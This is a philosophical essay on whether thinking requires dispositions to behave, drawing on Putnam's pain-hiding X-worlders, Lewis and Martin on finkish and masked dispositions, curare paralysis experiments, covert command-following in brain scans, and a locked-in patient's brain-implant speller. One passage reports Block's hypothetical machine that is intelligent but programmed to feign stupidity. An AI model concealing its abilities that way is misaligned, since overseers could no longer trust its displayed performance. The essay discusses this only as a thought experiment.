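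A disposition can persist while something stops it from showing. Stout points out that a sugar cube wrapped in cellophane is still soluble, although it won't dissolve if you drop it in water. He uses the example to defend behaviorism in the case of paralyzed surgical patients, but it applies at least as well to X-worlders, whose determination works like the cellophane. Putnam claimed that we can't even infer that a person in pain will "normally" behave in some way. If "normally" means "usually", he is right about the X-world. But if everyone on Earth wrapped their sugar, sugar would usually fail to dissolve, yet it would still dissolve when nothing interfered. A behaviorist could abuse this reply to explain away any counterexample by saying that something must have interfered, but Putnam's description of the X-world specifies what interferes.

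The philosopher Max Hocutt makes a related reply in *Spartans, strawmen, and symptoms*. He argues that few behaviorists ever thought people in the same state of mind all behave in the same obvious way. They usually claimed only that which state of mind a person is in makes some discoverable difference to how that person is disposed to behave. X-worlders probably meet this condition. If two of them, one in pain and the other not, were persuaded to give up their ideology, only the one in pain would scream.

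Hocutt's condition may be too easy to meet. *24.09 Minds and Machines*, an MIT philosophy course handout, observes that a person's fingers would twitch if someone put a probe into a certain part of their brain. If that counts as a disposition to behave, almost any difference between two brains will lead to different behavior in some circumstances, and Hocutt's version of behaviorism will be nearly trivial. A behaviorist has to say which circumstances count. Losing one's reason to hide a pain seems a much better candidate than a brain probe, because the pain can then have its ordinary effects.

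But a behaviorist who mentions reasons brings back the circularity problem. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts X-worlders with people who are paralyzed. A definition of pain can make an exception for a severed spinal cord without using any mental words, but an exception for X-worlders has to mention what they want and believe. Schlosser's repaired definition may avoid this problem.

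Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, says that X-worlders lack the disposition to express pain. For Block, a system's dispositions are roughly what it would do in response to various inputs, given its actual beliefs and desires. Its capacities are what it would do in response to those inputs if its internal state were also suitable, for example if it had different motives or no paralyzing drug in its blood. An X-worlder who is burned does nothing, so in Block's sense he has no disposition to scream. But he would scream if he stopped caring about his family's honor, so he has the capacity. Stout calls this capacity a disposition too, so his disagreement with Block is partly about words. On either usage, Putnam's story gives no reason to think that X-worlders couldn't express their pain.

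Stout considers a super-super-spartan, who would not express pain in any circumstances, and doubts that this person is in pain. He argues that to call a pain unbearable is to say that one can't bear it stoically, which is a fact about how one is disposed to behave. It therefore makes no sense to say that this person's pain is unbearable. And if pain just is the kind of state that becomes unbearable in its extreme forms, perhaps it makes no sense to say that the person is in pain at all.

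This is less persuasive than his first reply. "Unbearable" can also describe how bad a pain feels, and people use it for pains they bore in silence. Even if the word describes a disposition, a mild pain isn't unbearable, and it isn't obvious why a person would have to be capable of extreme pains to have mild ones.

Another of Stout's arguments, which he directs at zombies, does not apply to the X-worlders. Some stories about zombies involve aliens who imitate human beings, and Stout objects that a pretence needs a background of sincere behavior to give it a point. A total pretence "would not be a pretence at all", but simply a way of life. X-worlders have pretended for millions of years not to feel pain, but they pretend only about pain. They are sincere about their families and their honor, and this gives the pretence its point.

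If the X-world is coherent, a whole community can feel pain without anyone ever showing it. Pain would then not require actual pain behavior, though it might still require a disposition to such behavior.

### Hiding a thought

Thoughts are in one way easier to hide than pain. Pain has involuntary signs, which take training to suppress, whereas most passing thoughts have none. People need no training to keep quiet about a sum they have just done. When the X-worlder silently reminds himself that he mustn't scream, he is already having an occurrent thought that he keeps to himself. If he can keep his pains secret all his life, he can presumably do the same with thoughts like this one.

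Block extends the argument to intelligence, by which he means the possession of thought or reason. He argues that a machine could be intelligent but not disposed to act intelligently, because it is programmed to believe that doing so isn't in its interest. Block adds that a being who perfectly feigns stupidity still has the capacity to respond sensibly. So his machine, like the X-worlder, could reveal its mental states through behavior but won't.

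Beliefs are harder to hide completely than pain. According to the MIT handout, a story like Putnam's will be less convincing for beliefs and desires, though students are left to work out why. This is probably because a belief can affect almost anything a person does. Someone who thinks a bridge is about to collapse can easily deny it. To remove every sign of the belief, they would also have to cross the bridge whenever it was convenient and let their children play on it. We might still credit them with the belief if they were terrified the whole time and had an overwhelming reason for the deception. Without the fear or the reason, it would be more natural to conclude that they thought the bridge was safe.

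X-worlders hide their pain because they believe that screaming would disgrace their families, and they want to avoid disgrace. These attitudes affect their behavior by making them act calm. It is therefore difficult to extend the story from pain to a creature's whole mind. A creature that deliberately hid every thought and feeling would need a motive, and if it lost the motive, it would presumably stop.

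X-worlders also still walk around, raise families and discuss politics, so they don't lack behavior in general. According to the MIT handout, refuting the view that a mental life requires behavioral dispositions would take a convincing case of a thinking stone, an utterly incurable paralytic or a disembodied mind.

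## Dispositions that are blocked, removed or never triggered

An incurably paralyzed person will never move again, but may still have a disposition to move. A thing can have a disposition for as long as it exists and never show it, and it can even have one that it would fail to show if tested. To find out whether any thinker lacks all dispositions to behave, one first has to know what it takes to have or lose a disposition.

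### The simple conditional analysis

For much of the twentieth century many philosophers accepted a short answer, the simple conditional analysis:

*x is disposed to give response r to stimulus s if and only if x would give r were s to occur.*

A fragile glass, for example, is one that would break if someone struck it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), Ryle explicitly endorsed this analysis. Schlosser's formula for belief follows the same pattern, with a question as the stimulus and an assertion as the response.

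The simple analysis depends on the word "would", which Carnap had tried to do without. His rule for "soluble" was that if a thing goes into water, it is soluble if and only if it dissolves. This rule doesn't determine whether a sugar lump that never goes into water is soluble. The simple analysis does, because it can be true that a lump would have dissolved in water even if it ended up in a fire.

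Beliefs can go untested in the same way. Suppose Ruth, a night guard, smells smoke and comes to believe that the building is on fire, but the ceiling falls and kills her before the alarm rings or she does anything about the fire. She still had the belief. The simple analysis allows for this, because she would have shouted a warning if the alarm had rung. A disposition that is never triggered is therefore no problem for the capacity claim. The analysis runs into difficulty when the trigger would interfere with the disposition, or when something would block the response.

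### When the trigger removes the disposition

Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, regards a counterexample to the simple analysis by the philosopher C. B. Martin as decisive. A wire is live if it is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. In Martin's example, a live wire is attached to a safety device that senses contact and immediately makes the wire dead. The wire is live until something touches it, but it wouldn't conduct if touched, so the simple analysis implies that it is dead. The device could instead make a dead wire live on contact. That wire would conduct if touched, so the analysis implies that it is live, although it is dead until then.

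Martin called his device an electro-fink, and a disposition is finkish if its own trigger would remove it. Lewis argues that a disposition can take time to disappear and still be gone before it shows itself, because many responses take time too. An ordinary circuit breaker, for example, lets a current start but can cut it off before enough has flowed to electrocute anyone. He is replying to the objection that a disposition would show itself first unless it disappeared instantly, which happens only in science fiction.

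Suppose Ruth's ceiling holds, but her employer has installed a burglar defense system that floods the building with anesthetic gas when the alarm rings. The gas would knock Ruth out before she could shout, so according to the simple analysis, she is not disposed to shout when the alarm rings. But the gas has not been released, and Ruth has never heard of it. She is in the same state as a guard in an ordinary building who has smelled the same smoke, so if that guard believes there is a fire, Ruth does too.

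If the alarm did ring, the gas would stop Ruth's occurrent thoughts, such as those about which stairs to take. It might not end her belief, since she would presumably tell her rescuers about the fire when she woke up. If the gas also erased her memory of the last hour, she would lose the belief too. Either way, she has the belief before the alarm rings.

The dead wire that would become live has an everyday counterpart. Ruth may not have noticed the smoke, but if someone asked her whether there is a fire, she would look up, see it and say yes. By Schlosser's first approximation, she already believes that there is a fire, but in fact she would form that belief only because she was asked.

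### When something blocks the response

A glass in thick packing is still fragile, although it wouldn't break if someone struck it. Similarly, *Teleological Dispositions* considers a poison that is already at work in a person's body. The poison is disposed to kill, but it may not, because the person could take the antidote.

Packing and antidotes are masks. A fink changes the object that has the disposition, but a mask leaves the disposition in place and interrupts the process that would have led to the response. Turyn, in *On dispositional masks*, argues that we need this distinction to predict what will happen next time. A glass that has kept its fragility will probably break once it is out of its packing, but a glass that a fink has made strong may not. Turyn also points out that a mask can be present without ever interrupting anything, as when bubble wrap masks the fragility of a glass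 that nobody drops.

The same is true of abilities. Turyn discusses Ben, an excellent swimmer who watches a child drown in a lake while tied to a chair. Ben can't save the child, but he is still a good swimmer. Under the philosopher Michael Fara's definition, an ability is masked only if the person is trying to use it. Turyn objects that Ben's ability would still be masked if he saw that struggling was useless and sat still.

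Now suppose burglars have disconnected the gas, gagged Ruth and tied her to her chair. When the alarm rings, she neither shouts nor runs, but she still believes the building is on fire. The gag and ropes restrain her mouth and limbs but don't change whatever brain state would have made her shout. If someone took off the gag, she would shout at once, without having to learn about the fire again. Meanwhile, she can still think about how to escape.

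The gag alone would block only one of the dispositions that come with her belief, because she would still run for the stairs if her legs were free. A case meant to challenge the capacity claim has to deal with all of these dispositions.

### Lewis's repair

Lewis wanted to improve the simple analysis, not abandon it. He started from the idea that a disposition has a causal basis, which is a property that would combine with the stimulus to produce the response. In a fragile glass this is presumably something about its molecular structure. Slightly reworded, his analysis is:

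*x is disposed at t to give response r to stimulus s if and only if x has at t some intrinsic property B such that, if s occurred at t and x kept B for long enough, s and B would together cause x to give r, with B as the whole of x's own contribution.*

Each clause is there to prevent a particular mistake:

1. **B is intrinsic.** This means roughly that any exact duplicate of x would have B as well. Lewis's example is Willie, a weakling and a pacifist with a very big brother who is neither. Anyone who bothers Willie will get hurt, but the disposition to hurt them belongs to the brother.
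2. **x has B at t.** The dead wire lacks the relevant property until something touches it, so it isn't live beforehand.
3. **x keeps B for long enough.** We are to imagine that the stimulus arrives and the basis stays, even if in fact the stimulus would remove it.
4. **s and B together cause r.** Without this clause any property that x kept, such as its color, could serve as B.
5. **B is the whole of x's own contribution.** Imagine a glass that has one of the two properties it needs in order to break, and that would gain the other when someone struck it. The property it already has would help to cause the breaking, but the glass isn't fragile yet.

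Lewis rejects the seemingly simpler idea that the stimulus arrives and nothing intrinsic to x changes, because a glass that stayed unchanged when struck wouldn't bend or vibrate, and so wouldn't break. Similarly, if nothing in Ruth's brain changed when the alarm rang, she wouldn't hear it.

The analysis gives the right result for finks. The live wire would conduct if something touched it and it kept some property it now has, perhaps its free electrons. Ruth, in the building with the gas, is awake and in a certain state of mind. If the alarm rang and she stayed awake and in that state for a few seconds, she would shout, so she has the disposition to shout.

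The analysis doesn't deal with masks. When someone strikes the packed glass, it keeps its molecular structure and still doesn't break. Adding the condition that the glass keeps its structure makes no difference, because it does so anyway. Similarly, the gag removes nothing from Ruth's brain, but she stays silent. The analysis therefore seems to imply that the packed glass isn't disposed to break and that Ruth isn't disposed to shout.

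Lewis replied that we should describe the stimulus more carefully. A poison is a substance disposed to kill anyone who swallows it "without its antidote". Similarly, one could say that Ruth is disposed to shout if the alarm rings while she is not gagged. Lewis suspected that the choice between this approach and talk of masks was only a matter of "book-keeping".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds a tension here, because Lewis held that exact duplicates have the same dispositions. An unpacked duplicate of the packed glass is certainly disposed to break when struck, so the packed glass should have that same disposition, with no mention of packing. Turyn objects that the more careful descriptions never end, because infinitely many things can mask a disposition, and that people who call a glass fragile don't have a list of them in mind.

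Perhaps Ruth is disposed to shout and the gag masks the disposition, or perhaps she is disposed to shout only when she has no gag. The choice between these descriptions hardly matters for the question about thought, because either way she is disposed to behave in some circumstances, which is all that the capacity claim requires.

### Blockers inside the thinker

Ropes, gags and gas tanks are all external to Ruth. It is much less clear whether something can keep a disposition when the fink or mask is one of its own features.

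Handfield and Bird (2007), in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, argue that in general an object can't have a disposition if one of its own built-in features would remove that disposition whenever it was triggered. They adapt Lewis's story about a sorcerer who is fond of a fragile glass and will cast a spell to strengthen it if anyone strikes it. That glass is fragile, because it is just like the others from the same production line. But if the sorcerer instead enchanted the glass in advance, giving it a built-in feature that would change its structure whenever someone struck it, Handfield and Bird think it plausible that the glass wouldn't be fragile.

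They make the same point about masks with a more familiar example. Joon can't digest lactose, so he adds the enzyme lactase to his milk. He is still lactose intolerant, and the enzyme is an antidote. Jim's body makes its own lactase, and nobody would describe him as a lactose-intolerant man with a built-in antidote.

The philosopher Sungho Choi, who also rejects built-in finks and masks, proposes that when it is unclear whether a thing has a disposition, we can check whether a possible duplicate of it, under the same laws of nature, clearly does. The glass that the sorcerer merely watches over has many such duplicates, but the enchanted glass has none because all its duplicates are enchanted too.

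Randolph Clarke and Lauren Ashwell take the opposite view. Clarke imagines a strong man who acquires a feature that would take away his strength whenever he touched a heavy object. The man still has a strong man's muscles, and Clarke thinks he is strong until he touches a heavy object. Ashwell's example is a berry with poisonous flesh and a skin that nobody can digest. It is safe to swallow whole, but peeling it seems to expose a poison that was already there.

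Ashwell also argues that anyone who thinks ordinary dispositions are intrinsic should accept built-in masks. Suppose a second sorcerer would cancel the enchantment if anyone struck the glass. The glass would then break, so it seems fragile. But if the second sorcerer's presence makes it fragile, its fragility depends on its surroundings rather than being intrinsic.

*Powers opposed and intrinsic finks* (Kittle 2015) sets out Choi's objection that Clarke's reasoning leads to absurd results. Aluminum has the kind of structure that disposes metals to rust, but a layer of oxide quickly forms and protects it. A bird is heavy enough to fall, but it can fly. If built-in masks leave dispositions in place, then aluminum is disposed to rust and healthy birds are disposed to fall out of the sky.

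Kittle suggests that each side may be right about its own examples. Which disposition we mean depends partly on the circumstances we have in mind, and dispositions also differ in how reliably the response has to follow. A bird is disposed to fall in a vacuum, but in ordinary air it flies so reliably that it has no disposition to fall. Other dispositions require much less reliability. Clarke remembers a childhood game of American football in which he broke free with the ball and dropped it before he reached the goal. A boy might count as disposed to score if he would succeed in 30 percent of his attempts, and as disposed to drop the ball if he would do so in 20 percent of his runs. He could then have both dispositions, and one would sometimes mask the other.

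How long the blocker lasts may matter too. Fara accepts built-in masks only if they are temporary. If lemons give you a stomachache, he thinks you keep that disposition while a drink of milk briefly protects you, but lose it if an operation permanently changes your digestion. Handfield and Bird are willing to grant this. A man who is too drunk to add may still be disposed to add correctly, but if he can never hold twenty-digit numbers in his head, he isn't disposed to add them in his head. Choi doubts that duration is what counts. He imagines a brick that keeps changing from a block into a ball and back. Its block shape is only temporary, but while it has that shape it isn't disposed to roll.

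### A thinker blocked for life

The outcome of this dispute could decide whether the capacity claim is true. Imagine a child whose nervous system has suppressed every signal to her muscles since birth and always will. She hears people talking and, let us suppose, grows up thinking about what they say. If permanent built-in blockers destroy dispositions, this child has no disposition to behave, and the capacity claim is false so long as the description is coherent. If they only mask dispositions, she has plenty that she can never show, and she is no counterexample. A defender of the capacity claim therefore needs built-in masks to be possible, including permanent ones. (Total paralysis is the closest real condition to hers, while the paralysis that accompanies dreaming passes when the sleeper wakes.)

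The defender could argue that the blocker is outside the thinker. Handfield and Bird describe a pile of uranium with boron rods above it and a mechanism that will drop the rods if the radiation rises. The uranium alone is disposed to melt down, but the whole system isn't. Similarly, the part of the child's brain that thinks may be disposed to send commands, and the nerves that suppress them may be outside that part. But sending a command to a muscle isn't behavior in the sense of overt movement or speech. Handfield and Bird raise a similar difficulty about addition. Giving an answer is something a whole person does, and a part of the person's brain would have a rather different kind of disposition.

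Lewis allowed that one thing can have opposite dispositions. On his view, the enchanted glass is finkishly disposed to break when struck and also disposed not to break when struck. The child might likewise be disposed both to cry out and to lie still when she thinks there is a fire.

This creates what Handfield and Bird call the privileging problem. They consider a man who adds 189 and 277, forgets to carry, and answers 456 instead of 466. If he is disposed to give both answers, we need a reason to say that he is following the rule for addition rather than an odd rule that makes 456 correct. They suggest that evolution might supply one by explaining what each part of the brain is for. A behaviorist can't give the natural reason for saying that the child's disposition to cry out is the one that reveals her mind, which is that crying out fits what she believes. That reason uses her belief to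 select the disposition that was supposed to explain what believing is.

Choi's position suggests a further argument against the behaviorist. He describes a triangle with a built-in feature that would turn it into a rectangle as soon as someone started to count its corners. It is still a triangle until then, so being triangular can survive a built-in fink, whereas Choi thinks being fragile can't. Handfield's *Unfinkable dispositions* develops this into a general way of distinguishing dispositions from other properties such as shape.

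To apply the test to belief, suppose Ruth was born with a brain quirk that would erase any belief about a fire just as she was about to act on it or report it. She is now sitting in her office, frightened, thinking about the smoke. It is hard to deny that she believes there is a fire. If she does, and if Choi and Handfield are right, her belief is more like a shape than like fragility, and having it doesn't consist in being disposed to behave. A behaviorist can avoid this conclusion by siding with Clarke and Ashwell or by denying that Ruth has the belief, which seems less plausible.

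The dispute also affects Stout's reply to Putnam, which relied on what X-worlders would do if they no longer had a reason to hide their pain. An X-worlder's reason is part of his mind, and he may keep it until he dies. If the reason counts as a permanent built-in mask, Handfield and Bird's view implies that he has no disposition to scream.

### Masks without limits

Allowing permanent built-in masks would protect the capacity claim from the counterexample of the blocked child, but it could also protect the claim from every other counterexample. A defender can say that whatever keeps a thinker from behaving is a mask, and that the thinker would behave without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar objection to analyses of fragility that include the words "other things being equal". Critics suspect that these analyses amount to saying that a glass would break if someone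 struck it, unless it didn't. "She would show what she thinks unless something stopped her" is just as empty if anything can count as stopping her.

If there were no limits on what could mask a disposition, things that plainly lack the disposition would count as having it. Turyn discusses the proposal that a disposition is what a thing would do in ideal conditions, and repeats the objection by the philosophers David Manley and Ryan Wasserman that "everything is disposed to do everything that it could possibly do" on this proposal. Even a sheet of paper would be fragile, because it would break in conditions ideal for its breaking. *Knowledge-how and the problems of masking and finkishness* (Khalaj 2019) quotes a similar warning about abilities, that a rock would be able to write in Chinese because it would probably succeed if it tried in a world where it was sentient and educated.

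The weakest reasonable limit on masks is that they could have been absent. In *Modal dispositionalism and necessary perfect masks*, Vetter and Busse examine masks that could not have been. Imagine a woman who is disposed to sing and a God who necessarily exists and would necessarily prevent her from singing. If every disposition makes its response possible, as some philosophers hold, her singing is both possible and impossible. One way to avoid the contradiction is to deny that she was ever disposed to sing. But requiring that a mask could have been absent excludes very little, because almost any injury or defect might not have occurred.

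Turyn describes a stricter condition, due to Gabriele Contessa, on which something interferes with, or masks, a disposition only if removing it wouldn't give the object a new intrinsic property. Ruth's gag meets this condition. Whatever keeps the rock from writing doesn't, because the rock would need to gain a mind. Khalaj discusses a harder case, a pianist who has lost her hands. She still seems to know how to play, but philosophers disagree about whether she is still able to. New hands would be an addition to her body, so on Contessa's condition the loss of her hands isn't a mask. For the blocked child, the answer depends on what keeps her from moving. If her nerves and muscles are complete and a signal is holding them still, the signal may be a mask. If the nerves never grew, she would need something new before she could move, so their absence wouldn't be a mask.

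Manley and Wasserman propose a different limit. They hold that a thing has a disposition if it would give the response in a suitable proportion of the possible cases in which the stimulus occurs. Ruth would shout in most of the cases in which the alarm rings, because she is gagged in only a few of them. A child whose own body blocks every movement would respond in none of the possible cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that proportions are extremely difficult to make sense of here, since there are infinitely many possible cases.

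The capacity claim is falsifiable if its defender accepts Contessa's limit or Manley and Wasserman's, or restricts which triggers count, as Strawson does for his Weather Watchers. Under Contessa's limit, for example, a thinker who would need new nerves before doing anything would refute the claim. A defender who accepts no limit can always keep the claim, but only because no patient or imaginary creature could count against it.

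## Thinking under total paralysis

The blocked child is imaginary, but some drugs and diseases stop every voluntary movement in real people. The best-known early experiment on such paralysis tested a claim by John B. Watson, who launched behaviorism in American psychology in 1913. Watson held that thinking is itself movement, mostly slight movement of the muscles used for speech, which is a stronger claim than any about dispositions.

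### Watson's theory and the curare experiments

Watson based the theory partly on how children learn to keep quiet. A small child talks aloud while playing alone. Adults object, and the talk becomes a whisper, then a movement of the lips, and finally nothing anyone can see or hear. Watson thought the child was still talking at that point, with movements too small to notice. He thought muscles outside the larynx could be involved too, and supposed that deaf people who sign think partly with their hands. In the 1930s other psychologists found some support for him. Edmund Jacobson recorded faint electrical activity in the speech muscles of people who were imagining counting, and Louis Max found more activity in the arms of deaf people than of hearing people while both groups solved problems.

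But muscles may tense when people think without being part of the thinking, just as many people frown over a difficult sum. Testing this requires paralyzing the muscles and seeing whether thinking stops too. Curare, a South American arrow poison, paralyzes skeletal muscles by blocking signals from the nerves. In the 1940s some doctors believed that it also dulled consciousness, which mattered because anesthetists were starting to use it in surgery.

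In 1947 Scott Smith, an anesthesiologist in Utah, volunteered to be completely paralyzed to test whether he could still think. His colleagues gave him about two and a half times the dose of a paralyzing drug that stops a person's breathing, and kept him alive with artificial respiration. He answered questions with whichever muscles still worked, until none did. When he recovered, he gave an accurate account of what the others had said and done, and told them he had been thinking clearly the whole time.

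If thinking were movement of the skeletal muscles, Smith would have stopped thinking. Stout thought the surgical patient's memory might come from a nightmare. Smith's account is harder to dismiss, because his colleagues knew what had happened in the room and could check what he said he had heard and felt, though they had to take his word for what he had thought. Still, he took in everything around him, and it would be odd if he had been unable to think about any of it and hadn't noticed.

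Curare doesn't paralyze the heart, the gut or the pupils, and Watson sometimes wrote that people think with the whole body. Pupils do respond to thinking. In 2013 Josef Stoll and colleagues asked people to answer yes-or-no questions by doing mental arithmetic when the right answer was presented, and read the answers from the widening of their pupils. The method worked with some severely paralyzed patients. But because a pupil can only widen or narrow, its movement can show that someone is working hard but can't distinguish 7 × 8 from 6 × 9, so it can't be the calculation itself.

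George Topulos and colleagues later repeated the experience with modern drugs, and reported in 1993 that awake volunteers under complete paralysis could still think, feel and remember. Topulos had also worked on an earlier experiment, described in *Air hunger from increased PCO2 persists after complete neuromuscular block in humans* (Banzett, Lansing and colleagues, 1990), which found that people can feel short of breath even when their breathing muscles can't contract at all. Many researchers had believed that people have this feeling only when those muscles contract.

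In *Awake Total Neuromuscular Blockade as Experienced by Anesthesiologist Volunteers*, Schuller, Voss and Barry (2024) complain that researchers have neglected the experience of being paralyzed while awake, although anesthetists have used paralyzing drugs for more than 70 years. *Paralyzed while awake. Part 1* reports that the volunteers in the experiment could still answer questions with hand signals. One of the drugs felt like "a profound heaviness throughout the body". Readings fell on monitors that anesthetists use to judge whether a patient is unconscious, and one type of monitor produced numbers typical of anesthetized patients while the volunteers were answering questions.

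### Imagining tennis

Smith could describe his thoughts once the drug wore off, but many people with severe brain damage never recover enough to do so. Patients in a vegetative state open their eyes and have periods of sleep and waking, but they show no sign of awareness. In 2006 Adrian Owen and colleagues scanned the brain of a 23-year-old woman who had been in this state for five months after a road accident. When they asked her to imagine playing tennis, activity rose in an area that helps to plan movements. When they asked her to imagine walking through the rooms of her house, activity rose in areas that people use to find their way around. Healthy volunteers showed the same patterns.

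This is covert command-following, in which a person's response to an instruction shows in brain activity but not in movement. Critics suggested that the word "tennis" might have set off the activity automatically. Owen replied that the activity lasted for the full 30 seconds until the researchers told her to rest, whereas hearing a word has a much briefer effect.

The neurologist Lionel Naccache raised a different objection, which The Psychologist reported. The woman's motor pathways appeared undamaged, so if she was conscious, "why wouldn't she be able to engage in intentional overt motor acts"? A 2015 study by Davinia Fernández-Espejo, Stéphanie Rossit and Owen offered a possible answer. Another patient who followed commands only covertly had damage to the fibers that connect the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, to the motor cortex, which sends out commands for movement. Such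 damage could leave a patient able to form an intention but unable to turn it into a command for movement. This explains how someone could follow commands only covertly, but it doesn't prove that Owen's first patient had the same injury.

In 2010 Martin Monti and colleagues used the method to ask questions. They tested 54 patients who were in a vegetative state or showed only slight and unreliable signs of awareness. Five could produce the expected brain activity on command. The researchers taught one of these five a code in which he imagined playing tennis for one answer and walking around for the other. They then asked him six yes-or-no questions about his life, such as whether his father's name was Alexander. He answered five correctly and showed almost no activity for the sixth. The chance of guessing all five correctly is 1 in 32. He very probably understood the questions, remembered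 the facts and kept the code in mind, although nobody could communicate with him at the bedside.

His case is good evidence of occurrent thought that nobody could see, but weaker evidence of thought without any capacity for behavior. When doctors examined the five patients again, they found some sign of awareness in three.

### How often the tests are wrong

*Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024) combined results from 353 adults at six research centers. The researchers tested each patient with brain scans, electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG), or both. Of the 241 patients who didn't visibly respond to commands at the bedside, 60 (25 percent) responded covertly in their brain activity. The researchers also tested patients who could visibly follow commands, and the centers had already tried their methods on healthy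 people.

| People tested | Number | Share with a positive result |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy volunteers | 5 to 16 in each study | 70–100% |
| Patients who followed commands at the bedside | 112 | 38% |
| Patients who didn't, but showed other signs of awareness | 101 | 32% |
| Patients in a coma or vegetative state | 140 | 20% |

The tests therefore missed 69 of the 112 patients who could follow commands, and some healthy people too. Bodien and colleagues suggest that imagining an action repeatedly for several minutes takes more memory and attention than squeezing a hand once. They also set strict criteria to avoid false positives, which makes false negatives more likely. A newer method, which measures blood oxygen by shining infrared light through the skull, seems to miss fewer people. *Detecting cognitive motor dissociation by functional near-infrared spectroscopy* (2025) reports that the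 method detected covert responses in 7 of 44 patients who couldn't follow commands at the bedside, and missed 6 of 19 who could.

False positives have received less attention. Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues (2026), in *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following*, rebuilt ten published methods of EEG analysis and ran them on recordings from patients who had been given no command. Seven of the methods detected a "response" in at most 7 percent of patients, but the other three did so in 14, 22 and 23 percent. In patients comatose after cardiac arrest, those three detected responses in 12 to 27 percent. Repeating a test makes a false positive more likely. With one of the three methods, the share of patients with at least one positive result rose from 14 percent after one run to 63 percent after seven.

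The method with the 23 percent rate treated several measurements taken during one command as independent. When Gorenshtein and colleagues corrected this, the rate fell to under 1 percent in new patients, and the method still detected 93 percent of sessions in which stroke patients were imagining movements. Bodien and colleagues cite the uncorrected method among those their centers had tried on healthy people, so some of their 60 patients may be false positives. Scans and EEG also hardly agreed about which patients could follow commands, which is another reason for caution. Among patients who had both tests, 46 percent passed at least one, compared with 18 percent of those who had only a scan and 13 percent of those who had only EEG. A second test catches patients whom the first one missed, but it can also produce more false positives.

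Estimates of how many unresponsive patients can follow commands depend heavily on the tests' sensitivity and false positive rate. Suppose 25 percent of unresponsive patients test positive, and the tests detect 38 percent of those who can follow commands, as they did among patients who responded visibly. If the tests never gave false positives, about 65 percent of the unresponsive patients could follow commands. The figure would be about 60 percent if the tests gave false positives in 5 percent of patients who can't follow commands, and only about 12 percent if they did so in 23 percent. The assumed sensitivity is also doubtful, because patients who can't move may find the tasks easier or harder than patients who can.

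One genuine case would refute a claim about what all thought requires, so philosophers don't need to know the percentage. The patient who answered Monti's questions is a better case than most, since the researchers could check his answers against the facts. But it is hard to say what patients like him are disposed to do. More than half of Bodien's 60 patients showed other signs of awareness, such as following an object with their eyes. Diseases that attack movement directly are a better place to look for someone who thinks but has no voluntary movement left.

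### Spelling without muscles

Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) destroys the nerve cells that control voluntary muscles. Patients who accept a ventilator may develop locked-in syndrome, in which they are aware but can move little except their eyes. In complete locked-in syndrome, they lose control of their eyes as well.

*Spelling interface using intracortical signals in a completely locked-in patient* (Chaudhary, Vlachos and colleagues, 2022) describes a man in his thirties who communicated through an eye-tracking computer until August 2017, when he could no longer fix his gaze. His family then read his eye movements, and he later used a system that measured his eyes' electrical signals, until that failed in February 2019. He had already agreed to surgery using his eyes, and in March 2019 surgeons placed two 64-electrode arrays in parts of his brain that control movement.

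For almost three months, the researchers asked him to attempt or imagine movements of his hand, tongue and feet, and found no consistent response. On day 86 they let him hear his own brain activity as a tone, which rose when certain neurons fired faster. He was able to change the pitch on his first attempt. He learned to hold it high for "yes" and low for "no", and from day 106 he chose letters by answering a synthesized voice that read out the options.

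He used the speller on 107 days and produced intelligible text on only 44 of them, at about one character a minute. But the messages leave little doubt that he was thinking. He asked for his head to be higher when visitors came, for goulash soup and then pea soup through his feeding tube, and for an album by the band Tool. He invited his four-year-old son to watch a Disney film with him and suggested improvements to the software. On one good day he wrote, in German, "boys, it works so effortlessly".

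The research group's record is one reason for caution. In 2017 the first and last authors, Ujwal Chaudhary and Niels Birbaumer, had published a study in which four completely locked-in patients apparently answered questions through changes in blood oxygen in the brain. Spüler reanalyzed the data and disputed the result in *Questioning the evidence for BCI-based communication in the complete locked-in state* (2019). The journal's editors retracted the paper later that year. Their notice, *Retraction* (2019), cites investigations by the University of Tübingen and Germany's main research funder, which faulted how the authors had collected, handled and analyzed data. The authors refused to sign the notice and said they stood by their conclusions. Scientific American quotes Birbaumer defending the studies.

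The speller study doesn't depend on the earlier data, and it provides a better kind of evidence. Yes-or-no answers count as evidence only if the success rate is really above chance. The speller had 30 options at each step, so random choices would almost never produce a request for pea soup. Three authors judged which messages were intelligible, and they may have been generous with misspelled words, but even a generous reader couldn't find whole sentences about curry and potatoes in random letters.

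### Does thought fade when it has no effects?

Birbaumer had once expected such attempts to fail. In 2008 he and Andrea Kübler reviewed 35 severely paralyzed patients who had trained with brain-computer interfaces, devices that turn brain activity into commands for a computer. None of the seven who were completely locked in could communicate. Among the other patients, those with worse paralysis did no worse with the interface, so the problem seemed to arise only when patients lost all movement.

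Kübler and Birbaumer suggested that goal-directed thought fades in these patients. The idea comes from research on learning. A rat that presses a lever for food gradually stops pressing it when the food no longer comes, which psychologists call extinction. If people form intentions partly because acting on them gets results, someone whose intentions never have an effect may eventually stop forming them.

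Birbaumer, Piccione and colleagues (2012), in *Ideomotor silence*, call their ideas about thinking under total paralysis "speculations", and compare paralyzed patients with rats paralyzed by curare. In the 1960s Neal Miller reported that such rats could learn to change their heart rates for a reward, but his laboratory later failed to reproduce the results. *Habit learning and brain-machine interfaces (BMI)* describes a "thought pump" deep in the brain that may run down, at least partially, in totally locked-in people.

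The evidence that thinking fades in completely locked-in patients is mostly that they failed to operate brain-computer interfaces, which could have happened for other reasons. Chaudhary and colleagues mention irregular sleep, short attention and the damage ALS sometimes does to parts of the brain involved in thinking. Many of these patients also see poorly because their eyes dry out, which makes a visual display useless. The interfaces themselves may also have been bad. A patient's failure to operate one therefore doesn't show that he has stopped thinking.

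Some totally paralyzed patients have communicated through a brain interface. When the 2017 results came out, Switzerland Global Enterprise quoted Birbaumer as saying that they "overturn my own theory". Those results were later retracted, but other evidence remains. *Long-term use of a neural prosthesis in progressive paralysis* describes three people with late-stage ALS who controlled an interface for 27 months by attending to flickering lights. One of them became completely locked in during the study and could still operate the device accurately and answer yes-or-no questions.

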